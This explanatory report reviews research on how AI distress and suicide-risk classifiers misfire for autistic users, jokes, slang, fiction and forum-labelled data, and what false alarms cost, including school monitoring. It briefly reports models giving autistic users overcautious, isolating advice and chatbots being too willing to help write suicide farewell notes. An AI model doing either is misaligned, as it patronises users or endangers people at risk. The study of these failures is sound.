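Models miss indirect signs of danger more often than explicit ones. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for family caregivers, four language models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis statements but only 13.8% of indirect ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. Each model did worse on the indirect statements. The test had only 17 scenarios, a language model did the grading, and its "masked" signals are unrelated to autistic masking. The result supports the under-detection argument only if autistic people hint at danger more often than others do. Blunt autistic people might be easier to detect, since "I plan to kill myself on Friday" leaves little to interpret.

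Masking may also matter less in a chat than in a clinic, because people mask for other people. One user quoted by Ma, Zhang and colleagues wrote, "I don't have to mask with an AI." A chat classifier may therefore receive an autistic person's least masked writing, which would make missed cases less likely but could cause more false flags based on writing style.

Both errors could affect the same group. If a classifier gave all autistic people higher scores, they would have more false flags and fewer missed cases, and a higher threshold for them could correct that. If it reacts to their communication style but misses the way they report danger, they would have both more false flags and more missed cases, and no change in threshold could correct both.

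### How high the risk is

*The global burden of suicide mortality among people on the autism spectrum* (Santomauro, Hedley and Sahin) pooled earlier studies and estimated that autistic people are 2.85 times as likely as others to die by suicide (uncertainty interval 2.05 to 4.03). The ratio was higher for females than for males. The University of Queensland (2024), where the research took place, reported that autistic people without an intellectual disability had more than five times the risk of non-autistic people. Most autistic chatbot users probably do not have an intellectual disability.

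A lower figure, 2.56, is widely cited by mistake. It is the odds ratio for death from any cause in a large Swedish study. The odds ratio for suicide was 7.55, as *Citation Context Analysis of Autism Mortality and Suicide Findings* explains. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality*, a review of suicide prevention for autistic people, for example, gives 2.56 as the increase in suicide.

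Estimates of suicidal thoughts and attempts vary much more, because researchers studied different people in different ways. *Protocol for socioecological study of autism, suicide risk, and mental health care* gives pooled lifetime figures. van Bentum, Sijbrandij and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of a Dutch autism register for *Occurrence and predictors of lifetime suicidality and suicidal ideation in autistic adults*. Procyshyn, Weir and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 365 users aged about 11 to 25 of a British peer-support app in *Occurrence and Correlates of Suicidal Thoughts Among Young Autistic Users*, which also cites a meta-analysis of autistic people under 25. Baker, Lam and colleagues (2026) searched the US health records of 2.3 million autistic people for *Suicide attempt risk in autism*.

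| Group | Suicidal thoughts | Suicide attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people, lifetime, pooled studies | 34.2% | 24.3% | *Protocol for socioecological study* |
| Autistic people under 25, pooled studies | 25% | 8% | Meta-analysis cited by Procyshyn and colleagues |
| Adolescents in general | 12% | 4% | Cited by Procyshyn and colleagues |
| Dutch autism register, lifetime | 80% (thoughts or attempts) | Included in the 80% | van Bentum and colleagues |
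| Young autistic users of a support app | 63% | Not reported | Procyshyn and colleagues |
| US patients with an autism diagnosis | Not studied | 1.7% (recorded in 2016–2025) | Baker and colleagues |

The 1.7% is an undercount, since many attempts never reach a medical record and hospitals code others as something else. The 63% is probably too high for young autistic people in general, because people join a support app when they are struggling. But of all these groups, the app's users may be the most like people who confide in a chatbot. *Protocol for socioecological study* puts the risk for autistic people at 7 to 48 times that of the general population, but its general-population figures (4.9% for thoughts and 0.5% for attempts) appear to cover a single year, while its autistic figures cover a lifetime. The comparison among young people, which finds roughly double the risk for both thoughts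 and attempts, is fairer.

Researchers disagree about how much of the excess risk comes from autism itself. Baker and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which autistic people no longer had a significantly higher risk of self-harm after adjustment for psychiatric disorders such as depression. *Self-harm and suicidality experiences of autistic and non-autistic adults*, a study of people in midlife and old age, reports higher rates among autistic adults even after accounting for current depressive symptoms. If the second result holds more widely, a classifier trained to detect depression would miss some of the extra risk.

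Fluent writing does not show that a person is safe. *Underrecognized suicidality in higher functioning youth with autism spectrum disorder*, a review, describes research in which autistic people with an IQ of 120 or more had more suicidal thoughts. They may be able to describe a crisis in calm, well-organised prose.

### Why flag rates cannot settle the question

Because autistic people are at higher risk, a fair classifier would flag them more often. The invented classifier from earlier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose that 0.15% of non-autistic users' conversations come from someone at risk, and that the share for autistic users is 2.85 times as high, or about 0.43%. That ratio is for deaths and is only a stand-in, since nobody knows the ratio for conversations. The classifier would then flag 1.13% of non-autistic users' conversations and 1.38% of autistic users' conversations,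 which is 22% more, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

Equal flag rates would be more worrying. If the classifier flagged 1.13% of conversations in both groups and its false positive rate were still 1% in both, it would catch only 32% of the autistic users in danger. A company that compared only flag rates would see no difference between the groups.

Undiagnosed autism also makes the groups harder to compare. The review of suicide prevention mentioned above cites research that found signs of possible undiagnosed autism in 41.4% of people who died by suicide. A company that asked users about their diagnosis would count undiagnosed autistic users as non-autistic. This would put some of the highest-risk autistic users in the comparison group and probably shrink the measured differences between the groups.

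### A suicide questionnaire that works differently for autistic adults

To measure recall, an audit needs a reference standard that works for both autistic and non-autistic people. The SBQ-R, a four-item suicide questionnaire that Cassidy and colleagues tested on adults from both groups, does not meet that requirement. The table shows the statistical results alongside what the 15 autistic interviewees said.

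| Item | Statistical result | What autistic interviewees said |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ever thought about or attempted suicide | Not tested separately | No option fits between "a brief passing thought" and having a plan, and people can attempt suicide without a plan |
| 2. How often in the past year | Works the same way in both groups | The top option, "5 or more times", seemed low, and nothing captures how intense the thoughts were |
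| 3. Ever told someone | Failed the lenient test but passed the strict one | Six questioned its relevance, and one had "no one to tell" |
| 4. Likelihood of an attempt "someday" | Failed both tests | Eleven had difficulty with it, because "someday" could mean next week or in thirty years |

Item 3 was a slightly weaker indicator of suicidality among autistic adults than in the general population, with a factor loading of 0.69 against 0.71. A loading measures how closely an item tracks the underlying condition, with 1 being a perfect match. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that autistic people may have fewer people to tell and more trouble describing their feelings, so not having told anyone is weaker evidence that they aren't suicidal. Item 4 was a stronger indicator among autistic adults, at 0.86 against 0.80, even though interviewees called it almost unanswerable. These differences are small,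 and the statistical evidence is firm only for item 4, so the interviews give better reason to doubt the questionnaire.

The researchers advised against comparing total scores between the two groups or applying the usual cut-off to autistic adults. Their participants had no intellectual disability and most were diagnosed as adults, so the results may not apply to other autistic people.

The first item matters most for chat. Several interviewees described attempting suicide without a plan, when they were in crisis and had the means at hand, and some were unsure what counts as a plan. OpenAI's estimate of suicide risk among ChatGPT users counted explicit indicators of planning or intent. A classifier that relies heavily on planning might miss an autistic person who is at risk because they have intense suicidal thoughts and pills within reach. Nobody has tested this, and the interviews don't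 show whether unplanned attempts are more common among autistic people.

Researchers then rewrote the questionnaire with autistic adults to produce the SBQ-ASC, described in *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire* (Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues, 2021). They refined it through nine interviews and a survey of 251 autistic or possibly autistic adults, then tested it on 308 autistic adults, 113 who suspected they were autistic, and 268 non-autistic adults.

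The new version has five scored items. The frequency scale now goes up to once or more a day, and a new item covers how long the intense thoughts last, from under five minutes to over eight hours. People can use a picture of a measuring jug or thermometer to judge how likely a future attempt is. Unscored follow-up questions cover whether an attempt was planned and, if the person has never told anyone, why.

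The SBQ-ASC distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had not, gave consistent results when people retook it, and had the same structure for autistic and possibly autistic adults. But it also measures differently in non-autistic people, and its developers advise against using it to compare them with autistic people. They designed it for research and do not recommend it for predicting suicide attempts. An auditor could use it to study missed cases among autistic users, but could not use either version to tell whether those users are missed more often than non-autistic ones.

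In the same study, autistic participants averaged 14.3 on the PHQ-9, above the usual cut-off of 10, while non-autistic participants averaged 7.4. Much of this gap is probably real, since half of the autistic group reported current depression, compared with 24% of the non-autistic group. But the PHQ-9 also covers sleep, appetite, concentration and restlessness, which can be unusual in autistic people who are not depressed. If that inflates their scores, a classifier trained on PHQ-9 labels would learn to treat autistic ways of writing as signs of depression.

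### An AI-text detector and autistic writing

The closest thing to an audit by neurotype tested a detector of AI-generated text rather than a distress or suicide-risk classifier. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) examined a claim by autistic students and academics that software often mistakes their writing for AI output. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

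The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of posts by other writers. Posts in the autistic group were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, each cut to 300 words, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. In statistical models that also accounted for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for likely autistic writers in the first test and 50% higher in the second.

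Chambers and Kelley guessed people's neurotype from where they posted, without asking them. They compared posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 popular forums that had similar personal stories. They removed general posts that mentioned autism or came from anyone who also appeared in the autism group, and they tried to filter out relatives writing about an autistic family member. Each person contributed one post. Both groups still mix autistic and non-autistic people, because many autistic people post in general forums and some non-autistic people post in autism forums.

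The researchers suspect that this overlap hides a larger gap. It would if mislabelling were the only problem, but the groups also differ in subject. Every post in one group came from a forum about autism, and the filter removed any mention of autism from the other, so the detector may have reacted to the topic. Some posts written after 2020 may also be AI-generated, and the study would count those as false alarms. The usual explanation for such bias is that autistic writing is more predictable, but the two groups had nearly the same predictability and variation in sentence length.

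The detector does not measure distress, so the study does not estimate how often a distress classifier would wrongly flag autistic people. It does show that a classifier can flag two communities' posts at different rates when the obvious features of style don't explain the difference. The gap was 4 or 5 extra flags per 1,000 posts. A gap of the same relative size in a distress classifier's flag rates would be hard to interpret, because the invented classifier above produced a similar one (1.38% against 1.13%) without any bias.

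### What language models assume about autistic people

Language models increasingly label or grade conversations about distress, so assumptions built into them about autistic people could affect which conversations they flag. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and trained nine annotators to mark those prejudiced against autistic people. The researchers then gave the sentences, with their context, to four language models.

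The models often labelled sentences as prejudiced when the annotators did not. Among the sentences where the models' labels differed from the annotators' unanimous label, Llama 3 labelled 42 as prejudiced that no annotator had. In 29 of the 42, autistic people were talking among themselves, and 34 contained negative words such as "burden", "harm" or "stupid" that the writers had not aimed at autistic people. One writer, for example, was criticising an organisation for describing autistic people as broken.

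The models were small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the annotators agreed only modestly across the full dataset. Detecting prejudice is also a different task from detecting distress. But the models' errors are relevant, because "burden" is a warning sign for suicide too. An autistic person who writes that society treats them as a burden is making a political point, while one who writes "I am a burden" may be in danger. A classifier that reacts to the word alone would flag both. If developers trained it to ignore the word, it would miss a real signal, since autistic and possibly autistic adults in the SBQ-ASC study together scored 18.5 on a measure of feeling like a burden, against 10.2 for non-autistic adults.

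*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o judges 300 short dialogues in which one speaker was blunt or took words literally. In one, a speaker says that someone's words "cut like a knife" and the other asks whether anyone is bleeding. An advisory board of autistic people had revised the dialogues. GPT-4o regularly said that the direct or literal speaker needed to improve, calling such speech tactless or lacking in empathy, and rarely criticised the other speaker. It became more neutral when the prompt mentioned autism or neurodiversity. The experiment measured judgements of manners, and a model that finds a message rude won't necessarily flag it as suicidal. But if a model like this labelled the training data for a risk classifier, the classifier could learn its reading of tone.

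Telling a model that a user is autistic doesn't always help. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. They posed the dilemmas with and without a statement that the user was autistic. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation when the user disclosed autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 74.4% of the time after a disclosure and 15.5% without one. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dating, new experiences and confrontation.

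Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep people isolated. The researchers had built each dilemma around a stereotype, and the confrontation dilemmas tested whether models treat autistic people as dangerous. Disclosing autism changed most models' advice in those dilemmas, though less than for invitations, and the change did not closely match their advice to users who claimed to be dangerous. This is weak evidence that models treat autistic users as a threat, but much stronger evidence that one sentence about autism can change what a model infers about a user. The same sentence might lead a distress classifier to raise its score, or to miss real distress by attributing it to autism.

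### Three untested routes to error

The next three possibilities are inferences from how neurodivergent people use chatbots and from the categories that OpenAI has published. Nobody appears to have tested them. The closest work, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), evaluates how chatbots answer users with conditions that include mania, insecure attachment and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it does not measure who gets flagged.

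Autistic users give reasons for preferring a chatbot that have little to do with the unhealthy attachment in OpenAI's emotional-reliance category. Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe people who use ChatGPT to get through sensory overload, interpret ambiguous messages from coworkers, or avoid exhausting friends with repeated questions. Someone who writes "you're easier to talk to than anyone I know" may mean that the chatbot helps them keep their job and their friends.

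A classifier that reacts to the stated preference would flag that person wrongly. One that follows OpenAI's definition would need evidence of harm to the rest of the person's life, and a few messages may not contain any. But some flags would be right. One poster in the same study could no longer send an email without ChatGPT's help, and others complained that it encouraged delusional ideas by agreeing with them. A chatbot that advises autistic users to stay at home, as the models in Wohn and colleagues' experiment did, could also contribute to the isolation that this category is meant to detect.

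**Mania and ADHD.** During a manic episode, people may talk very fast, jump between ideas, start ambitious projects and hardly sleep. Someone with ADHD might send thirty messages at two in the morning about four unfinished projects when this is normal for them. Clinicians separate the two partly by asking whether the behaviour is a change for that person, since ADHD is long-standing and mania comes in episodes. A classifier that scores a single conversation has no record of what is normal for the user.

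Even a low rate of mistaking ADHD for mania could matter, because ADHD is much more common than manic emergencies. If 3% of users have ADHD and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them as manic in a given week, it would produce 300 false flags per million users. OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania is about 700 possible emergencies per million. The classifier could also miss real cases, because people can have both ADHD and bipolar disorder. If a user describes a sleepless, frantic week as "just my ADHD", it might overlook a manic episode.

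Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a mental health condition, not a neurotype, but it seems to be more common among autistic people. In the SBQ-ASC study, 9.4% of autistic participants and 1.9% of non-autistic participants reported having it. OCD involves unwanted, intrusive thoughts, which can include images of harming oneself or others. Someone might write "I keep picturing myself pushing a stranger onto the tracks" because the thought horrifies them. A classifier for suicide or violence might wrongly flag such messages because they describe harm explicitly and repeatedly.

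People with OCD confide in chatbots. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. Some posters used ChatGPT to confess or to ask repeatedly whether a fear was true. Barkhuff chose the posts by keyword and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common this is. But a confession is the kind of message a classifier would flag, so someone who confesses habitually could be falsely flagged many times. OpenAI's safety summaries could make that more likely if they carry an intrusive image into later chats but leave out the person's horror at it.

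Distress about the thought is a useful clue, and a language model can apparently use it. One reply that *A clinically validated framework* rates as safe tells the user that people who want to act on such thoughts don't usually feel horrified by them. A classifier could learn the same distinction, but it shouldn't treat horror as proof of safety, because people with OCD can also be suicidal. One poster in Barkhuff's study, whose words Barkhuff rephrased for privacy, turned to ChatGPT during a spiral of obsessive thoughts because "I need some reassurance or I might hurt myself."

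## Can the way someone talks set off a false alarm?

Anyone can type "this essay is killing me", whatever their gender, language or neurotype. A distress classifier learns from texts labelled "at risk" or "not at risk", and it gives higher scores to features that are more common in the "at risk" texts. These include signs of danger, such as a stated plan, but also words such as "die" that merely tend to accompany it. If the training data contain few jokes about death from people who are well, the classifier is unlikely to learn to score a joke differently from a disclosure.

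Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, found this kind of error in private Instagram chats donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. Some false alarms came from messages that combined "I" with words such as "cut". In one exchange, someone had apparently used red food to fake a cut finger, and their friend was laughing about it. The classifier first labelled this a real disclosure of self-harm, and changed the label only when the researchers gave it the rest of the exchange.

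### Labels that come from a forum

Researchers can't interview thousands of strangers, so many of them use the forum where someone posted as the reference standard. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a screening system this way. They labelled all 50 of their posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, as unsafe, and all 200 of their posts from forums about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and general emotional support as safe.

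In the full system, a language model acting as a frontline worker labels each post safe or unsafe, or passes it on. A second model acts as a risk specialist and a third as a legal reviewer. If none of them can settle a post, it goes to a human. The researchers compared a single model call with majority votes and with "adaptive sampling", which keeps querying the model until one label is clearly ahead. Every version that reached decisions missed 10% of the SuicideWatch posts and flagged 44 to 47 of the safe posts (22.7% to 23.7%).

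The system missed the same five posts each time. Two of the writers explicitly denied suicidal intent, one was asking how to help somebody else, and two expressed distress indirectly. The models' instructions defined unsafe content to include any expression of suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm. By that definition, the labels on the first three posts were probably wrong. Without those posts, the system missed 2 of 47, about 4%. A denial doesn't prove someone is safe, though, so a clinician might have kept some of the original labels.

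Karnam and Joshi also blame the labels for the false alarms, because people in depression forums write distressing posts too. That is plausible, since some people may describe suicidal thoughts in a depression forum. But the paper describes only the missed posts individually, so the share of flagged posts that were mislabeled is unknown. If half of the flags were right, the false positive rate would be about 13%. Better labels could also reveal more misses, because the study counts all of the roughly 150 unflagged posts as correct decisions, and some may come from people in danger.

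On the forum posts, adaptive sampling, which collects more votes from the model, removed only two of the 47 false alarms that a single call produced. The paper's headline result, a 40% cut in false alarms, comes from a different dataset, made up of chatbot replies, where the number fell from about seven to four. Repeated sampling can correct errors when the model's label varies between calls, but not when the model consistently labels a way of writing as dangerous.

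Forum labels do more harm when developers train on them, because the classifier may learn to recognise the forum. Training on a mother's SuicideWatch post about her son would teach it to label worried relatives as suicidal, and training on a suicidal post from a depression forum would teach it to treat such posts as safe.

Labels from clinicians are better but still uncertain. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 151 transcripts of mental-health conversations. Two clinicians rating the same transcript agreed exactly on the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time, and on self-harm 83.9% of the time.

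### Jokes, slang and emoji

The best way to test whether style affects a distress classifier's scores would be to take one message from a person whose risk is known, rewrite it as a joke or with swearing, slang or emoji, and compare the scores. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of texts that annotators judged equally severe.

In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) collected 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for memes about suicide. Annotators rated the severity of each meme on a scale based on a clinical interview, and marked any metaphor, pun or irony. The researchers then ran three general moderation tools on the memes. The table shows how often each tool flagged a meme for suicide or self-harm.

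| Severity of the meme | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Suicide planning | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Suicide attempt | 66% | 43% | 58% |

Azure's tool and Llama Guard flagged memes with no suicidal severity about as often as memes that express a wish to be dead. Some flags on the no-severity memes may be correct under moderation rules, for example if a meme depicts a suicide method. The severity labels describe the meme, not the person who posted it, so the 14% to 30% range is only a rough guide to false alarms about people.

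Humour also lowered scores. Azure's tool tended to score figurative memes lower than literal ones of the same severity. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in newer language models that can interpret images. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of them at rating severity, with an average F1 of 0.72, but it tended to overrate the mildest memes and underrate the most severe. It also underrated figurative memes more often than literal ones, even when it had correctly identified the figurative language.

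The classifier in the Instagram study sorted messages into real disclosures, talk about other people, and exaggeration or humour. Qadir and colleagues examined 83 mistakes it made on single messages. If a system flagged only the messages classified as real disclosures, 20 of these mistakes would be false alarms (15 jokes and 5 remarks about others) and 46 would be misses. In 39 of the misses, the classifier mistook a real disclosure for a joke.

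Giving the classifier the surrounding conversation raised its accuracy from 89% to 91% and its recall for real disclosures from 73% to 79%, but the share of jokes it correctly recognised fell from 97% to 94%. Context therefore prevented misses but seems to have added a few false alarms. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text and one of its tables differ on whether jokes or disclosures were the largest category. More context may not always help. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that models detect suicidal thoughts less accurately as a conversation gets longer.

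Slang also causes errors. One false alarm came from a teenager or young adult who was embarrassed about messaging someone and wrote that they "literally wanna kms" ("kill myself"). In another chat, athletes complained about running "suicides". Qadir and colleagues present that exchange as an example of exaggeration, but the word there is the name of a sprint drill.

Swearing could raise or lower a classifier's score. In the Instagram chats, offensive language was more common in jokes than in the other categories, so a classifier trained on them might treat swearing as a sign that the writer is fine. The safety filter in DistressBench, by contrast, flagged mostly heated language. Neither study tested the effect of swearing by adding it to otherwise unchanged messages.

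*Just a Scratch* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied emoji by training small open language models on 5,206 posts labelled as self-harm or not. Giving the models a guide to what 100 emoji can mean in talk of self-harm raised the best model's F1 from 0.84 to 0.88. Moving or swapping the emoji in a fifth of the training posts that contained emoji lowered F1 by 2.5%. These results show that the models used emoji, but not whether adding a laughing face to a message changes its score.

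Emoji may be a less reliable guide in chat than in this dataset, where some appear almost entirely in one class of post. One appears 1,337 times in the self-harm posts and 56 times in the others, while another appears 445 times in the other posts and never in the self-harm ones. Ghosh and colleagues also show a post about being "on the edge of losing it", with emoji that suggest conflicting readings. ChatGPT-4o classed it as not self-harm and Gemini as possible self-harm.

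### Fiction, questions and recovery stories

Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses narrower rules for labelling messages as expressing suicidal intent. Its rules exclude song lyrics and metaphors such as "I died laughing", so a flag on a songwriter's verse about hanging would count as a false alarm.

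They also exclude documents that a user shares but addresses to someone else. A strict reading would exclude a farewell note to a parent that the user has pasted in for editing. That could be a serious omission because, according to Axios, most models in Transluce's simulations were too willing to help with farewell notes.

The same rules exclude suicidal intent in the past tense, so a classifier that flags "last year I wanted to die" would be wrong by this standard. Nobody appears to have measured how often classifiers flag recovery stories. Ghosh and colleagues give one example of the opposite error, a post about struggling with self-harm "again" that ended with hashtags about recovery. Two of their three models classed it as not self-harm, and one model's explanation cited the post's hopeful language. There was also a false alarm on a post that described worries as weeds and thorns that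 drew blood. A model classed it as self-harm without the special training but not with it.

Students, nurses and researchers ask about suicide in factual terms. The closest test of whether such questions set off false alarms is a RAND study of chatbot replies from August 2025. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots generally did well on the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions. Their answers to intermediate-risk questions varied widely, the study's lead author says in PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. When chatbots declined to answer, they often suggested a friend, a professional or a hotline. That would feel much like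 a false alarm to a nursing student, though the study tested the chatbots' replies and not whether the questions were flagged.

### People who hint

Current chatbots rarely miss a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure, ranging from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help.

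Results are much worse when the user only hints. Mock and colleagues published SAFE-Teen in November 2026. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenagers, aged 13 to 17, in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The scenarios branched so that the same teenager might, for example, state a fact plainly, share part of it, hint at it or deny it. Another language model graded the replies against 22 criteria. One criterion was whether the chatbot recognised indirect risk factors for suicide when the teenager never mentioned suicide, and the chatbots failed it in 225 of 435 cases (52%).

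The researchers repeated the test, this time telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. This cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%.

The models' written reasoning suggests a possible cause, which is that they usually noticed the warning signs but did not always connect them to danger. Clinicians had marked these signs in the teenagers' opening messages. The reasoning left out a marked sign in only 1% of cases, but in 30% it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk. After a full disclosure, it treated the sign as a safety concern in 89% of cases.

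The 52% is probably higher than the failure rate per conversation, because a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any branch. The teenagers were simulated, and the grader agreed moderately with clinicians on how well a chatbot had responded. SAFE-Teen graded the chatbots' replies, so a separate classifier might have caught some of these failures. None of its 22 criteria penalises a crisis response to a teenager who is fine, so a chatbot that treated every sad message as an emergency would do well on the benchmark.

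Dedicated safety models also miss hints. *YouthSafe* (2025) introduced a model trained on risks specific to young people. In a category that covers self-harm, grooming and mental health, its F1 was 0.66, against 0.18 for Aegis, an existing model, but its recall was only 59%. It missed some young people who described personal struggles or past trauma without any explicit sign of risk.

### What tolerance for jokes costs

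Teaching a classifier that jokes about death are harmless can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the classifier miss people at risk who joke. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, all 2,707 posts that are not about self-harm contain what the researchers call a casual mention, such as a remark after spilling coffee that the writer might as well electrocute themselves next. Only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts contain one. A model trained on these posts can learn to treat a joke as a sign of safety, and its high scores on similar posts would not reveal the mistake.

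Some people disclose through jokes, as the 39 missed disclosures in the Instagram chats suggest. The invented classifier catches 1,350 of 1,500 people at risk in a million conversations and raises 9,985 false alarms. Suppose half of the false alarms are jokes, and a fifth of the people it catches were also joking. If the company makes it ignore jokes, about 5,000 false alarms disappear, but it also misses 270 more people at risk, and recall falls from 90% to 72%.

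Precision rises from 12% to 18%, so reviewers would see an improvement. But the classifier misses one more person in danger for about every 18 users spared a false alarm.

### When a style error becomes a group disparity

Some groups may joke about death more than others. In this invented example, a classifier treats everyone's jokes alike. Among people who are well, it flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 6% of joking ones. It catches 80% of the people at risk who write plainly and 50% of those who joke.

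| | Group that jokes in 10% of conversations | Group that jokes in 30% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Recall | 77% | 71% |

The second group gets more false alarms and more misses. The gap in false alarms is 1 percentage point, which is the 20-point difference in how often the groups joke multiplied by the 5-point difference in false positive rates between joking and ordinary conversations. This assumes the classifier is equally accurate on both groups' jokes. If it is less accurate on one group's jokes, there will be a gap even between people from the two groups who joke equally often.

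Some evidence suggests that exaggerated talk of self-harm differs by gender. In the Instagram chats, male participants tended to exaggerate about self-harm, female participants to discuss other people's experiences, and non-binary participants to describe their own. A classifier that handles jokes badly would therefore make more mistakes on the male users' messages. But the study had only 30 male participants and 14 who were non-binary or did not state a gender, and all participants had volunteered their chats. It also does not report the classifier's errors by gender.

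The link between style and group is closer for dialects, idioms of distress and autistic directness, because the style is part of what distinguishes the group. The same may be true of mental illness. The forum posts that Karnam and Joshi's system flagged came from communities for people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, whose members routinely describe symptoms. If the labels were right, people who already have a diagnosis would get many of the false alarms, though many of the flags were correct if the labels were wrong.

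Other styles come from what someone is doing, such as writing crime fiction, studying nursing or telling their recovery story to help others. People in any demographic group may do these things, so a company might find no gap in false positive rates by gender, race or language even if its classifier repeatedly flagged the same novelist by mistake.

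## What does a false alarm cost, and who bears it?

The burden of a false alarm depends mainly on what follows the flag. A novelist whom a classifier keeps flagging may only have to dismiss a banner every few days, or she may have to convince a worried friend that the dying character is invented. Responses range from displaying a helpline number to sending police to someone's home, and chatbot companies publish little about how these responses affect people who didn't need them. For the more intrusive responses, the closest field evidence comes from American schools, where software scans students' writing and alerts staff.

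### A banner or a changed reply

The case for accepting many false alarms is strong when the classifier only triggers a banner. A missed case can end in a death, while an unneeded banner takes one click to dismiss. The hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate shows about seven banners to people who are well for each one it shows to a person at risk. That seems acceptable if even a few of the people at risk call.

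Some of the seven may benefit too. Anthropic tells users on its help page that they don't have to be in crisis to contact a helpline, and that many people do so when they are stressed, lonely or having a hard day. It also says studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress. Only people who make contact get that benefit, and Anthropic doesn't say what share do so after seeing the banner. It acknowledges that people sometimes have to wait when helplines are busy, so banners that send many extra callers could lengthen the queue for people in danger.

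A banner can also interrupt a conversation that was helping. Someone who is describing their divorce to a chatbot and suddenly sees a suicide hotline may conclude that they have said too much. Rerouting to another model changes the reply itself, and OpenAI's argument for rerouting applies to people in acute distress, not to people flagged by mistake. A more cautious tone could irritate some people flagged by mistake, as it did the autistic adults who found models' advice infantilising.

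### A stranger reads the chat

Human review also intrudes on users' privacy, though they may never notice. In a million conversations, the hypothetical classifier produces 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones, so reviewers would read the private chats of up to 10,000 people who are well. Reviewers can stop some false alarms before they reach anyone else, but in school monitoring many still get through.

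In *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, Bryan and Lurye (2025) investigated Gaggle, whose software monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 US school districts. An algorithm scans what students write on school devices and accounts, day and night, for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence. Gaggle's employees then review a screenshot of each flagged passage and alert the school if they think it may be serious. OpenAI's alerts also go through an automated scan and then human review.

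Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. According to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. So even after human review, precision was only a little over a third.

The Lawrence figure covers every kind of alert, including mistaken ones about nudity in photography students' work, so precision for suicide alone could be higher or lower. Officials judged which alerts were non-issues, so a student who hid their distress well would have been counted as one. The figure is also not a false positive rate, because calculating that would require knowing how much harmless writing set off no alert. Lurye notes that the companies don't disclose their false alert rates, so the public learns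 them only where schools keep their own records.

Flagged writing can also reach people who were never meant to see it. When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, they received links to almost 3,500 student documents. The links had no password, and the documents still had students' names on them. They included poems, college essays, role-play with chatbots, and writing about depression and heartbreak. The district apologised, and Gaggle's links now require a login after 72 hours.

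A review system can block a request for help. Student journalists in Lawrence tested what set off Gaggle, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*. The software sent one email containing the word "suicide" to Gaggle instead of the teacher it was addressed to. Gaggle passed it on to administrators, and nobody told the student that the teacher hadn't received it.

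### An alert to a parent, a friend or a school

Staff who receive Gaggle's alerts describe benefits. A counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Another welcomed even false alarms as a chance to meet a student she didn't know. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages for the staff member who would read the alerts. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

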